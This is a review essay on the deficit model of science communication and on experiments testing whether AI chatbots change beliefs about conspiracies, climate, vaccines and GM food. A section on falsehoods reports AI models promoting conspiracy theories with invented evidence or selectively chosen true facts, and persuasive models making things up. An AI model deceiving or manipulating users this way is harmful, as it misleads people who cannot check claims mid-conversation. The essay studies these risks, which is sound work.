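Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres (2022), in *Science Beliefs, Political Ideology, and Cognitive Sophistication*, object that researchers have drawn large conclusions from a few unusual topics. They asked two American samples, of 691 and 1,018 people, about 17 statements on subjects that a separate group had judged politically divisive, including climate change, evolution, vaccines, nuclear power, homeopathy and detox treatments. Basic science knowledge correlated with overall acceptance of the scientific position at 0.36 in one sample and 0.37 in the other, accounting for about 13% of the variation. Political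 ideology accounted for about 2%. Ideology was a better predictor than knowledge only for a group of four topics: climate change, evolution, the Big Bang and a statement about gender.

This correlation is much higher than the 0.14 in the older surveys, probably in part because Pennycook and colleagues measured whether people accept particular claims, whereas the older surveys asked whether people approve of science. Someone who knows that antibiotics don't kill viruses is more likely to know that homeopathy doesn't work, so the correlation is partly between one piece of knowledge and another. Pennycook and colleagues also didn't hold education constant. Still, the difference suggests that knowing more science has more to do with what people believe than with how warmly they feel about scientists, which matters for knowledge transfer.

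Pennycook and colleagues also distinguish two ways in which the gap between Democrats and Republicans can widen among people who reason well. In the first, Democrats who reason well accept the science more than other Democrats do, while Republicans who reason well are no different from other Republicans, so reasoning hasn't made anyone less accepting of the science. In the second, which Kahan's explanation requires, Republicans who reason well accept the science less than other Republicans do. In the first sample, reasoning ability was never associated with more acceptance in one party and less in the other. In the second sample, it was for only climate change, evolution and the Big Bang. Across all topics, parties and samples, reasoning ability was associated with accepting the science in 40 of 68 cases and with rejecting it in six.

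Those totals depend on which topics the researchers chose, and some choices are odd. For instance, it is debatable whether any position on the accuracy of stereotypes is "pro-science". The researchers also kept participants who failed at least one attention check, who made up nearly half of the second sample. Even so, the three topics that did polarise are all on Drummond and Fischhoff's list. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Knowledge usually goes with accepting the science, except on a few subjects where people's views have become a sign of their political or religious side.

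### Opponents who think they know

Americans' views on genetically modified food hardly differ by party, but people who strongly oppose it seem at first to fit the deficit model very well. Fernbach, Light and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of American adults for *Extreme opponents of genetically modified foods know the least* (2019). The more strongly people opposed modified food, the less they knew about science and genetics, and the better they thought they understood modified food. The researchers found similar results in France and Germany, and for attitudes to gene therapy. In all, more than 2,000 people took part, according to CU Boulder's *Genetically modified food opponents know less than they think, research finds* (2019).

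The scoring could have produced part of this result. Each quiz answer earned between −3 and 3 points, depending on how sure the person was, so a confident mistake lowered the score more than a hesitant one. Overconfident people would then score badly because of their overconfidence. Fernbach and colleagues addressed this by repeating their analyses, scoring each answer only as right or wrong.

If the result holds, it is harder to do what the deficit model recommends, which is to teach people more science. People who believe they already understand a subject have little reason to look for an explanation, and an AI explainer mostly answers people who ask. But the survey can't show that ignorance caused the opposition. Someone who dislikes modified food may say "I understand this very well" to express how strongly they feel. They may also know a lot about seed patents or weedkillers, which a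 genetics quiz doesn't cover.

*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding* (2023) cites similar findings for opponents of vaccines and, from Light and colleagues (2022), for a wider range of scientific issues. But it links high confidence to extreme attitudes in general, including enthusiasm for science. This may be why *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* (2016) found that people who thought they knew more were, on the whole, more likely to call modified food safe. The average depends on how many confident supporters and confident opponents are in the sample.

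Fernbach and colleagues did not find this pattern for climate change, which is again the exception. In the 2016 study, people who actually knew more about global warming were less likely to agree that humans cause it. An explanation of public doubt based on opponents of genetically modified food therefore won't apply to climate sceptics, who may know the science and reject it for other reasons.

### What surveys can't show about teaching

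None of these surveys gave anyone new information, so they can't show what happens when someone learns something. The correlation could easily overstate the effect of teaching, because people who already like science read more about it and so do better on quizzes. It could also understate the effect, because a quiz with six or ten items measures knowledge crudely, and measurement error pulls correlations towards zero. Most of the items are also irrelevant to the attitude in question. For example, there is no reason knowing how lasers work should change anyone's mind about nuclear waste.

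A survey can't show how learning a fact would affect people's attitudes if hardly anyone surveyed knows it. Ranney and Clark made this point in *Climate Change Conceptual Change* (2016), after finding that almost no Americans could explain the basic mechanism of global warming. The Earth absorbs sunlight and gives off the energy as infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb some of that radiation and slow the escape of heat.

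In a series of experiments, Ranney and Clark taught people the mechanism of climate change. Between 2 and 45 minutes of instruction improved people's understanding, and the improvement lasted. Both conservatives and liberals also became more likely to accept that climate change is happening, and the researchers saw no sign of polarisation. This is good evidence against the claim that explaining climate science to Americans is futile or makes things worse.

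This result is weaker evidence that understanding the mechanism changed people's minds. In another of the experiments, seven relevant statistics with no mechanism also raised acceptance, and in yet another, misleading statistics lowered it. People apparently changed their attitudes to match whatever information they were given, so a change of attitude after a lesson doesn't show that they have become better judges of the evidence.

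McPhetres, one of Pennycook's co-authors, and other colleagues ran a similar test on genetically modified food in 2019. Over five weeks, students learned the basic science behind modifying a plant's genes. Their attitudes became more positive, they were more willing to eat modified food, and they thought it less risky. This fits the finding by Allum and colleagues that knowledge of genetics predicts views of modified food better than general science knowledge does. But over several weeks, the students may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. The result also may not extend to topics where changing your mind can lose you friends, which is unlikely with modified food.

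Results for climate change are less uniform than Ranney and Clark's experiments suggest. In *Attention over content* (2026), a study of climate education, people who already accepted climate change trusted misinformation less afterwards if they had paid more attention to the material, but attention made no such difference among sceptics. The study measured trust in false claims, which may be harder to shift than agreement with true ones. Attentive readers may also differ from inattentive ones in other ways.

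### Which information was missing?

Besley and Yeo (2026), in *The Evidence Against the Deficit Model May Not Be What You Think It Is*, argue that science communication researchers have taken the wrong lesson from the surveys. The weak correlation concerns only textbook knowledge. They see substantial evidence that other kinds of information can change what people believe and feel, and that such changes often go with changes in behaviour. They list information about risks and benefits, social norms (what other people do and approve of), self-efficacy (a person's confidence that they can do what is needed) and trustworthiness. They add that well-designed one-way communication can supply such information.

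A parent deciding whether to have a child vaccinated against measles may know what an antibody is but not how the risk from the vaccine compares with the risk from the disease. They may wrongly think that most parents they know have refused, or suspect that the doctor earns money from each injection. They may not know how to get an appointment outside working hours. A science quiz would reveal none of these gaps in information, though someone could fill them in a few sentences.

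If Besley and Yeo are right, much of what critics wanted to discard is worth keeping, because explaining things to people is worthwhile even without a dialogue, and "facts don't change minds" is false as a general rule. The teaching experiments support this and go slightly further, suggesting that scientific facts can also change attitudes when they are directly relevant to the question.

The deficit model, which attributes doubt about science to a lack of scientific knowledge, doesn't adequately explain why people doubt. A parent who distrusts a doctor's motives lacks information about the doctor, and perhaps about the health service, which is close to what Brian Wynne meant by the "body language" of science. A communicator must learn something about a particular parent to find out what information that parent lacks, as the contextual model recommends. Some people may not lack any relevant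 information. Among the hierarchical individualists in Kahan's survey, those who scored highest on science literacy and numeracy were the least worried about the climate, and a person who objects to stem cell research on moral grounds may understand it perfectly.

Besley and Yeo's list also makes the communicator's purpose more important. An explanation of the greenhouse effect leaves someone better informed whether or not they change their mind. A statement that most of one's neighbours have had the vaccine can be true and useful, but communicators often choose it because it persuades people, and the same kind of statement could also spread a bad idea. If an AI explainer is meant to transfer knowledge, a change in attitude is therefore a poor measure of its success. A better measure is whether users now know what they asked about, including the risks and the reasons for trust that a textbook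 would leave out.

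## Do facts supplied by an AI system change beliefs?

Conspiracy theories explain events as secret plots by powerful people. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) reports two experiments with 2,190 believers. People who discussed their theory with an AI system that argued against it lost about 20% of their belief on average, and the change was still there two months later. These results give good reason to doubt the usual explanation of why people hold on to such theories, which psychologists have long treated as the standard example of beliefs that resist facts. According to that explanation, believing in a plot gives people a sense of certainty or control, or ties them to a group, so they have a motive to ignore evidence against it.

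These people already had opinions, and many had collected evidence for them. That makes the experiments a harder test of whether information changes minds than teaching the greenhouse effect to people who have hardly thought about it would be.

### How the experiments worked

The procedure had five steps:

1. Participants described in their own words a conspiracy theory they believed, and the evidence that had convinced them.
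2. The AI model GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into one sentence. Participants rated how sure they were that the sentence was true, from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone whose belief wasn't really a conspiracy theory or who gave a rating below 50.
3. The researchers assigned people at random to talk with the model about their theory or, in the control group, about a neutral topic. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.
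4. For conversations about a theory, the researchers gave the model the person's reasons and rating, and instructed it to "very effectively persuade" them to stop believing. The exchange had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.
5. Participants rated the same sentence again. In the first experiment, the researchers asked once more after 10 days and after two months.

In that experiment, belief fell 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. The follow-ups showed no significant rebound, and the effect remained even if everyone who dropped out is assumed to have returned to their old belief. Belief also fell among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, though only by about 6 points and with a wide margin of error.

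The 20% fall was in average belief, not in the number of believers. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up rating it below 50, compared with 2% of the control group. Most of the others who discussed their theory still leaned towards it.

The result also didn't show why belief fell. The AI system gave people facts, but its replies were also patient and polite, and they addressed what each person had said. Some believers may have deferred to it because they thought a machine would be neutral. An advocate of the engagement model could reasonably credit the two-way conversation.

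### Taking the conversation apart

To separate these explanations, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) changed one feature of the procedure at a time. Study 1 used GPT-4 with 1,290 participants, and Study 2 used the newer GPT-5.2 with 903. The table shows how far belief fell, in points out of 100, from a starting average of just over 80.

| Study | Version | What the researchers changed | Fall in belief |
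| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Standard dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| 1 | Informing | They told the AI to report the evidence rather than persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Short replies | They told the AI to be as brief as possible | 13.8 |
| 1 | Open persuasion | They warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Debate | They presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | General statement | They kept participants' own evidence out of the sentence to be rated | 13.3 |
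| 1 | Early rating | They took the first rating before participants set out their evidence | 10.3 |
| 1 | No facts | They told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard dialogue | Nothing, apart from the newer model | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | They replaced the conversation with one tailored message | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | They had the AI chat about an unrelated subject | 1.4 |

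Only the version without facts clearly weakened the effect. The researchers told the model not to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any other appeal to reason, but it still had to state clearly that the theory was false. It used stories, analogies and feelings instead. In 91% of its first messages, it acknowledged the emotions behind the belief and asked people to think about those the events had affected, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Belief fell by 3.8 points with this version, but some of that fall might have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in Study 2's control group. An AI seems to change people's minds very little when it calls a belief false without giving facts or reasons, even if it is sympathetic.

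In the informing version, the researchers told the model to give accurate information about the evidence and address the participant's claims in detail, instead of telling it to persuade. The model rebutted those claims about as much as before but did much less to build rapport, and belief fell by about the same amount. When told to be brief, the model wrote about half as many words and made a third fewer factual claims. It mostly cut the friendly material, and the effect was no weaker.

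Two versions tested whether the measurement had exaggerated the effect. The sentence that people rated often included their own evidence, so someone who gave up one bad argument might have seemed to give up the whole theory. Leaving that evidence out made no detectable difference, and neither did taking the first rating earlier, before people could notice gaps in their own case.

Deference to AI doesn't explain much of the effect either. Costello and colleagues pooled three experiments and found that the effect was about 2 points larger for each step up a seven-point scale of trust in generative AI. But people whose trust was well below average still lost about 11 points of belief. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin and colleagues, 2025), 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another unwarranted belief with an AI. Telling some of them that they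 were talking to a human expert made no significant difference to how much their beliefs changed.

*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment in which Americans talked to an AI in the days after the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. These conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs more than reading a fact sheet did. Based on an analysis of the language, the paper attributes this to encouraging critical thinking and caution as well as to factual rebuttal. Few facts were settled so soon after the event, which may be why caution mattered more.

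### How much the comparisons can show

Most of the changes made in Study 1 had no detectable effect, which doesn't prove that they had none. People's beliefs moved by very different amounts. The margins of error that Costello and colleagues report imply that these shifts had a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of about 21 points. The uncertainty in a group's average is roughly this figure divided by the square root of the number of people, which gives 1.9 points for the 127 people in the informing version and 1.2 points for the 333 in the standard dialogue.

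The difference between the two averages has an uncertainty of √(1.9² + 1.2²), or about 2.2 points. By the usual statistical standard, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a real difference only if it is at least about 2.8 times its uncertainty, or about 6 points here. Costello and colleagues put this minimum at 6 to 7 points for the various versions, or 53–63% of the full effect of the standard dialogue.

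If informing were 3 points less effective than persuading, Study 1 would probably not have detected the difference. The researchers' best estimate is that informing reduced belief by half a point more than persuading did, but the plausible range runs from about 4 points less to 5 points more. They can be much surer that informing kept at least half of the effect, with a probability of 97% or higher for every version except the one without facts.

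Study 2 had larger groups and could detect a difference of about 4.6 points. The single message produced an estimated 79% of the dialogue's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. The back-and-forth probably adds something, but most of the effect occurred without it.

### What this means for the deficit and engagement models

These results support the deficit model's claim that information can correct a mistaken belief. They give less support to its explanation that people doubt because they know too little science. The AI answered the particular evidence participants found convincing, rather than teaching them general science. For example, it explained that the flag on the Moon stood out because a rod ran along its top edge. Believers who said they had already heard and discussed many counterarguments changed their beliefs about as much as other believers. They had lacked a good answer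 to their own reasons, which fits Besley and Yeo's view that the kind of information matters more than general knowledge. Costello and colleagues write that AI models are "remarkably good at addressing this deficit", meaning the shortage of good counterevidence that reaches believers.

The engagement model gets less support. Rapport had almost no association with how far belief fell, and the best estimate is that the conversation itself added a fifth of the effect. But the single message was very different from a leaflet, because the AI wrote it after reading the person's own account of what they believed and why, as the contextual model recommends. This isn't engagement in the fuller sense, since participants could influence only the reply. Engagement also has purposes that a belief rating can't measure, such as giving the Cumbrian farmers a way to correct the scientists who advised them.

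*Just the Facts* also has no condition in which people read a generic text, so it can't show how much tailoring matters. Several studies of scientific topics compare a chatbot with ordinary written material, and their results are less favorable to the chatbot.

### Climate change

Czarnek and colleagues (2025) report the clearest success for AI on climate change in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*. They asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 named one. The most common were that climate change has natural causes (15%), that the problem felt overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). Participants then either discussed their reservation with an AI, discussed an irrelevant topic, or read a consensus message, a statement of how many relevant experts agree on a claim.

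The AI conversation weakened people's conviction in their reservation, while the consensus message had no significant effect on it. Both improved attitudes to climate action in general, but the conversation improved them more. About 35–40% of the conversation's effect remained after a month. But the comparison favours the AI, because the consensus message wasn't designed to answer most of these reservations. For example, someone can agree with climate scientists about the cause of the warming and still worry about the cost of climate policy.

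The result was weaker in a closer comparison, in which Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland tested conversations with ChatGPT against a press release summarising a climate science report. Scimex's summary for journalists, *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*, describes the effects on sceptics as small, inconsistent and likely to fade. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects had disappeared after two weeks.

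Remshard and colleagues' own experiment is closer to how people use an AI explainer. They recruited 1,201 Americans who were already worried about the climate and often misjudged which personal actions cut emissions most. Some discussed the question with an ordinary chatbot, and some with a chatbot that had the correct emissions figures and instructions to personalise its answers. Others searched the web or did nothing. Participants started the conversations themselves and didn't know a test would follow.

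Participants ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce emissions. The average error was 4.01 for people who used the specialised chatbot, 4.18 for those who searched the web, 4.23 for those who used the ordinary chatbot and 4.26 for those who did nothing. The specialised chatbot group did significantly better than the ordinary chatbot group and the group that did nothing, but its lead over the web search group just missed statistical significance. The groups didn't differ on a simpler test, in which participants rated each action's effect as small, moderate or large.

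Remshard and colleagues conclude that web searches also improved knowledge, but on average the searchers scored closer to people who did nothing than to users of the specialised chatbot. It seems safer to say that the specialised chatbot helped slightly and that neither of the ordinary tools clearly helped. The specialised chatbot's users were also more willing than the web searchers to take high-impact actions, and what they had learned about the actions didn't explain the difference. This fits less well with the idea that AI changes minds only by supplying facts.

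The participants in these experiments used an AI because researchers asked them to. People also differ in how far they believe what an AI tells them. Dandan Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate claims about the climate, then analysed the conversations and asked participants how credible they found the answers. Credibility depended most on differences between people. Those who accepted the scientific consensus, followed climate change closely, already knew ChatGPT or were younger found its answers more credible. Answers that were more positive or richer in content also seemed more credible, while answers that cited authorities were associated with slightly less extreme attitudes.

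These are correlations, so they don't show that ChatGPT changed anyone's beliefs, but they suggest that the people most impressed by an AI's account of climate science already agree with it. The experiments on conspiracy theories give some reason for hope, because people with little trust in AI changed their minds too. However, the researchers made sure that everyone in those experiments read the answers.

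### Vaccines and genetically modified food

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the fairest comparisons between a chatbot and written material. HPV is a virus that causes most cervical cancers. The 1,297 participants were parents in the United States, Canada and Britain whose children hadn't had the vaccine, or who weren't sure whether they had. Some spent at least three minutes reading their own government's material on the vaccine, which was about 600 to 700 words long. Others spent at least three minutes talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which was given their main reason for not vaccinating and instructions to encourage them to vaccinate.

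Parents then rated how likely they were to have their child vaccinated within a year. The government text raised this rating by 0.53 standard deviations compared with receiving nothing. A chatbot that wrote in its usual style raised it by 0.48, and one that kept to three sentences per message raised it by 0.33. After 45 days, only parents who had read the government text still gave higher ratings than parents who had received nothing, by 0.17 standard deviations. None of the approaches increased the number of children vaccinated.

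The trial doesn't prove that the leaflet's effect lasts longer than a conversation's. It was slightly smaller than planned, and more parents dropped out of the chatbot groups. Sehgal and colleagues also describe two trials with better results for AI. In one, a chatbot raised American parents' intentions to vaccinate more than a government brochure did, but the parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured the effect in the same session. In the other, parents in China who could consult a chatbot for two weeks were substantially more likely to book or obtain the vaccine, but the comparison group received nothing.

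The leaflet may have done so well because parents' worries about a vaccine are fairly predictable, so a good writer can answer most of them in 600 words. Conspiracy theories vary much more, and so does the evidence people offer for them. If this is right, a tailored answer is most useful when the writer of a leaflet couldn't have predicted the question.

Research on genetically modified food fits this explanation. In an experiment published in 2022, people who read rebuttals of the common arguments against such food became much more positive about it, and those who began with the most negative views changed the most. Choosing the arguments through a simple scripted chatbot was no more persuasive than seeing them all in a list. Unlike current systems, that chatbot couldn't compose new answers.

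Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, had 813 people in China discuss their concerns about modified food with a chatbot based on the DeepSeek-V3 model. On a seven-point scale, average attitudes toward the food rose from 3.77 to 4.62, and willingness to eat, buy and share it rose from 3.59 to 4.61. Giving the chatbot both a person's demographic details and their view of the risks improved attitudes by a further 0.19 points, mainly among people who were already less worried. Giving it only one of these made no significant difference.

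The rise looks large, but the study had no comparison group that skipped the conversation or read an article instead. The researchers therefore can't separate the chatbot's effect from the effect of answering the same questions twice in a study that was obviously about modified food. The participants were also unusually well educated (94% had some college education). The effect of personalisation was small, but that result is more reliable because the researchers varied personalisation at random.

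On scientific topics, a conversation with an AI often changes attitudes for a while, but it doesn't reliably change them more than good written material does. The effects also seem to fade faster than those on belief in conspiracy theories, perhaps partly because the studies measured different things. A belief about a past event can rest on a few claims that stay refuted, while an intention to vaccinate a child or change one's diet has to last for weeks alongside other demands.

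### The same method works for falsehoods

If good evidence changes people's beliefs, claims that only sound like good evidence might change them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued either for it or against it. A fact-check classified about nine in ten of the theories as false. If the AI had deceived a participant, the researchers told them so after measuring the effects and had the AI correct its false claims.

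The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against one. The standard version, with its safeguards in place, argued for the theories just as readily and raised belief by about as much, 11.9 points. One participant was initially about 50% sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour, and was 99% sure after a conversation full of invented evidence.

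In both experiments, participants given arguments for the conspiracy theory rated them as stronger, and felt they had learned more new information, than participants given arguments against it. So a change of belief or a feeling of having learned something doesn't show that an AI explainer has transferred knowledge, and users can't check a dozen claims in the middle of a conversation.

The researchers found some evidence that truth has an advantage. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Corrections also worked well, reducing belief to below its starting level. And when the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its case for the theories raised belief by just 4.6 points, while its case against them was about as effective as before.

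That instruction worked partly because it led the model to disobey the other one. In about 15% of the conversations in which the model was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory as it set out the facts. In the rest, it still misled people with mostly true claims, by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. An AI explainer can therefore leave the user with a false conclusion even when every sentence is accurate.

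The effect of safeguards also varied between developers. A later experiment tested four leading models, all of which have since been replaced. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories when instructed to, and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories instead, and belief fell by 14 points.

Ordinary AI explainers have no instructions to spread conspiracy theories, so these experiments show what a malicious or careless operator could do rather than what usually happens. Research on political persuasion raises a broader worry. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Hackenburg and colleagues that tested 19 AI models on 707 political issues, with nearly 77,000 participants and more than 91,000 conversations. Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, by about 1.6 percentage points for each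 tenfold increase in computing power.

The most effective strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues tested was to tell the model to use many facts and a lot of evidence. This result agrees with *Just the Facts*, but the strategy also came with a drop in accuracy. Science Media Centre Spain, summarising this study and a related one on elections, reports that the more persuasive the AI was, the more it got wrong or made up. This is probably because a model told to produce more facts in favour of one side runs out of accurate ones.

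The problem may be less severe in science, where the side with the better evidence has more true things to say. Short replies in *Just the Facts* also reduced belief about as much as long ones, so a system doesn't need to overwhelm people with claims. Still, a developer who trained an AI explainer to change as many minds as possible would reward it for whatever convinces people, and an invented statistic may convince them as well as a real one.

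### Informing without trying to persuade

Some people will think an AI explainer should still aim to change beliefs, and their argument is serious where the evidence is overwhelming and a mistake could cost lives. Vaccination against HPV, for example, prevents most of the cancers the virus causes, and a doctor who only recited the evidence to a hesitant parent might seem to be neglecting a duty. The argument has limits, though, because a doctor knows the patient and answers for the advice, while one AI system may give the same push to millions of people, including on questions where its developers turn out to be wrong.

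*Just the Facts* weakens the argument for persuasion, because the AI reduced belief by about as much when it only informed people as when it tried to persuade them. The study could have missed a moderate difference, so informing may be somewhat less effective. But a developer who gives up persuasion probably keeps most of the benefit. In the HPV trial, chatbots instructed to encourage vaccination did no better than a government leaflet. That trial had no chatbot that only informed parents, which would have been a useful comparison.

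The "informing" in *Just the Facts* was not neutral, however, because the researchers told the model to explain why particular claims were true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. Nobody has shown that an AI explainer would work as well if it listed facts about the Moon landings and left the verdict open. Many of these theories also have very little good evidence behind them, so an honest summary sounds much like an argument against them.

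When the evidence is mixed, a system designed to inform will answer differently from one designed to persuade. Suppose someone asks whether a food supplement prevents colds, and a few small trials suggest a slight benefit while others find none. A system designed to inform will report this and rightly leave the user unsure. One designed to persuade has to pick a side first, and can then argue for it convincingly using only true statements. Developers could test for this using claims with strong, weak and mixed support, and checking whether users' confidence ends up matching the evidence.

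In the standard dialogue of *Just the Facts*, the researchers deceived participants by telling them that the AI was "neutral and non-judgmental" when it had been instructed to change their minds. Such deception can be acceptable in a supervised experiment, but it would be hard to defend in a product that people consult about their health. It may also be unnecessary, since belief still fell by 9.1 points when the researchers openly told participants that the AI would try to persuade them.

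Even an honest explanation that changes someone's mind about one claim may not help them judge the next one. In the month-long study *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), conversations with an AI lowered people's belief in false claims but did not make them better at spotting new ones on their own.

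## Do simple AI explanations produce understanding or only the feeling of it?

As the experiments on conspiracy theories showed, people can feel that they have learned something when an AI has misled them. "I understand" can mean several things. Suppose an AI tells someone that antibiotics kill bacteria and that viruses cause colds. An hour later, the person may be able to recall this, and may also be able to use it to work out that antibiotics won't cure flu. Or they may just feel that they have grasped the subject, whether or not they can do either.

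Knowledge transfer requires people to remember what was explained, and usually to be able to use it. The feeling of understanding matters because people rely on it when they decide whether to ask another question, check a second source or see a doctor. It is a good guide only if it is stronger in people who have learned something.

### The case for simple summaries

Since 2012, the journal PNAS has published short lay summaries of its papers alongside the technical abstracts. Markowitz (2024), in *From Complexity to Clarity*, found that the scientists' lay summaries were only slightly simpler than their abstracts. He then gave 800 of the abstracts to GPT-4, with the journal's instructions for authors. GPT-4's summaries used more everyday words than the scientists' and were easier to read. They scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on an index of simplicity.

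Markowitz then ran two experiments with American readers, who saw either GPT-4's summary or the scientists' own summary of each paper. In the first, 274 people read three summaries each and rated each summary's author on seven-point scales. They rated authors higher for trustworthiness (4.70 for GPT-4's summaries against 4.42 for the scientists' own) and credibility (4.72 against 4.47), but slightly lower for intelligence (5.00 against 5.15).

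In the second experiment, 250 people each read five summaries, answered a multiple-choice question about each one and described the research in their own words. Their descriptions were more accurate after the GPT-4 summaries, averaging 0.92 against 0.72 after the others, though the type of summary accounted for only about 3% of the variation in scores. The gain in trust shrank to 0.07 points and was no longer statistically significant.

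This is decent evidence that simpler wording helps people recall what they have just read, but it has weaknesses. Two GPT models scored the descriptions, and they may have given higher scores to wording close to GPT-4's. The two groups didn't differ significantly on the multiple-choice question, which avoided that problem. Markowitz also picked the pairs of summaries that differed most in everyday vocabulary, so a typical pair would probably show a smaller gain. And someone can describe a summary perfectly even if it misstates the research. Markowitz left expert checks for such errors to later researchers.

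Newer models are probably better on that last point. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from single biomedical papers, and that the larger models rarely made things up. However, the models were weaker at criticising methods and spotting contradictions, and they were given tightly structured instructions, unlike a layperson's question to a chatbot.

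### Easy texts and confident readers

The main psychological argument against simple explanations is the easiness effect. When a scientific text is easy to follow, laypeople tend to agree with it more, trust their own judgment of it more and feel less need to consult an expert. In the first experiments, Lisa Scharrer, Rainer Bromme and their colleagues gave people arguments for medical claims in two versions, one with technical terms and one with everyday words in their place. The topic was equally complicated in both, so the researchers reasoned that readers of the easy version were no better qualified to judge the claim.

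Real journalism has a similar effect. *Accessible science reporting can foster overconfidence in readers* (Fradera, 2017) describes an experiment that Scharrer and other colleagues reported in *When science becomes too easy*. They asked 73 Germans to imagine that a friend with a health problem wanted to know whether a claim was true, such as that eating chillies lowers blood pressure. The participants read articles from the popular press and from digests for medical readers. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims, felt more confident and were less likely to think they needed an expert.

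Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, describe two possible causes. Readers may conclude that the subject is simple because the text was, or they may mistake the ease of reading for a sign that the content is familiar and true.

Prior beliefs make a difference. *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims* (Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler, 2021) reports a study of 43 students who firmly believed that humans cause climate change. Each student read four texts, two attributing climate change to human activities (methane emissions and felling trees) and two to natural causes (the Sun and the Earth's orbit). One text of each kind was easy and the other was full of technical terms. The table shows average ratings for the two texts that agreed with the students' beliefs, on scales from 1 to 7.

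| Rating after reading | Easy text | Difficult text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 |
| Credibility of the author | 5.40 | 3.95 |
| Trust in own judgment | 4.56 | 3.51 |
| Wish to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 |

For the texts that blamed natural causes, easiness made no significant difference to any of these ratings. This mildly reassuring result suggests that simple writing alone doesn't win people over to something they firmly reject. But the sample was small, and the study included only one side of the climate debate.

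In the same data, students' agreement hardly changed after the easy text (from 5.58) but fell after the difficult one (from 5.30). The effect may therefore be that jargon made them doubt a claim they had good reason to accept. Experiments of this kind show that confidence differs between two texts, but a researcher also needs to measure how well people judge claims after reading each text before calling the higher confidence excessive.

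Salzmann and colleagues found the easiness effect when they showed 179 university students short animated videos about psychology papers. The students were all studying other subjects. Those who watched plain-language versions rated the research as more credible than those who watched versions based on the scientific abstracts (5.16 against 4.56 out of 7). They were also more confident that they could evaluate it, though their average confidence was 3.52, below the middle of the scale. They were not significantly more willing to make a decision without further information, and they were just as interested in learning more. So the loss of interest in checking, which would be the most harmful part of the easiness effect, may be the least dependable.

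### An answer or a list of links

An AI explainer also spares people the work of finding and comparing sources, which might be how they learn. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) tested this in seven experiments with 10,462 participants in all. People learned about a topic from either ChatGPT or a Google search, for as long as they liked, and then wrote advice on it for a friend. According to Melumad's own account, *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, those who had used ChatGPT put less effort into their advice, which was shorter, less factual and more generic.

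In one experiment, 1,501 other people rated the advice without knowing how its writers had learned about the topic. They found the ChatGPT users' advice less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it's shallow* adds that the pattern held even when the researchers gave both groups identical facts. This suggests that the ChatGPT users' advice wasn't worse only because they had received less information.

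Writing advice is closer to using knowledge than answering a quiz is, so these experiments measure something Markowitz's didn't. But the advice also reflects how hard people tried. Someone who knows plenty may still write two dull sentences, particularly in a study that pays the same whatever they write. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out this limitation. A person choosing a treatment for their own child would probably ask more questions. On Remshard and colleagues' climate quiz, users of the ordinary chatbot and web searchers scored about the same.

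The ChatGPT users in Melumad and Yun's experiments also felt that they had learned less than the web search users did. If AI answers simply created an illusion of understanding, the ChatGPT users should have felt they had learned at least as much. People may judge how much they have learned partly by how hard they worked, and web searches take more work. That would fit the easiness effect, because a person can feel they have learned little about a subject and still feel sure that the answer they read was right.

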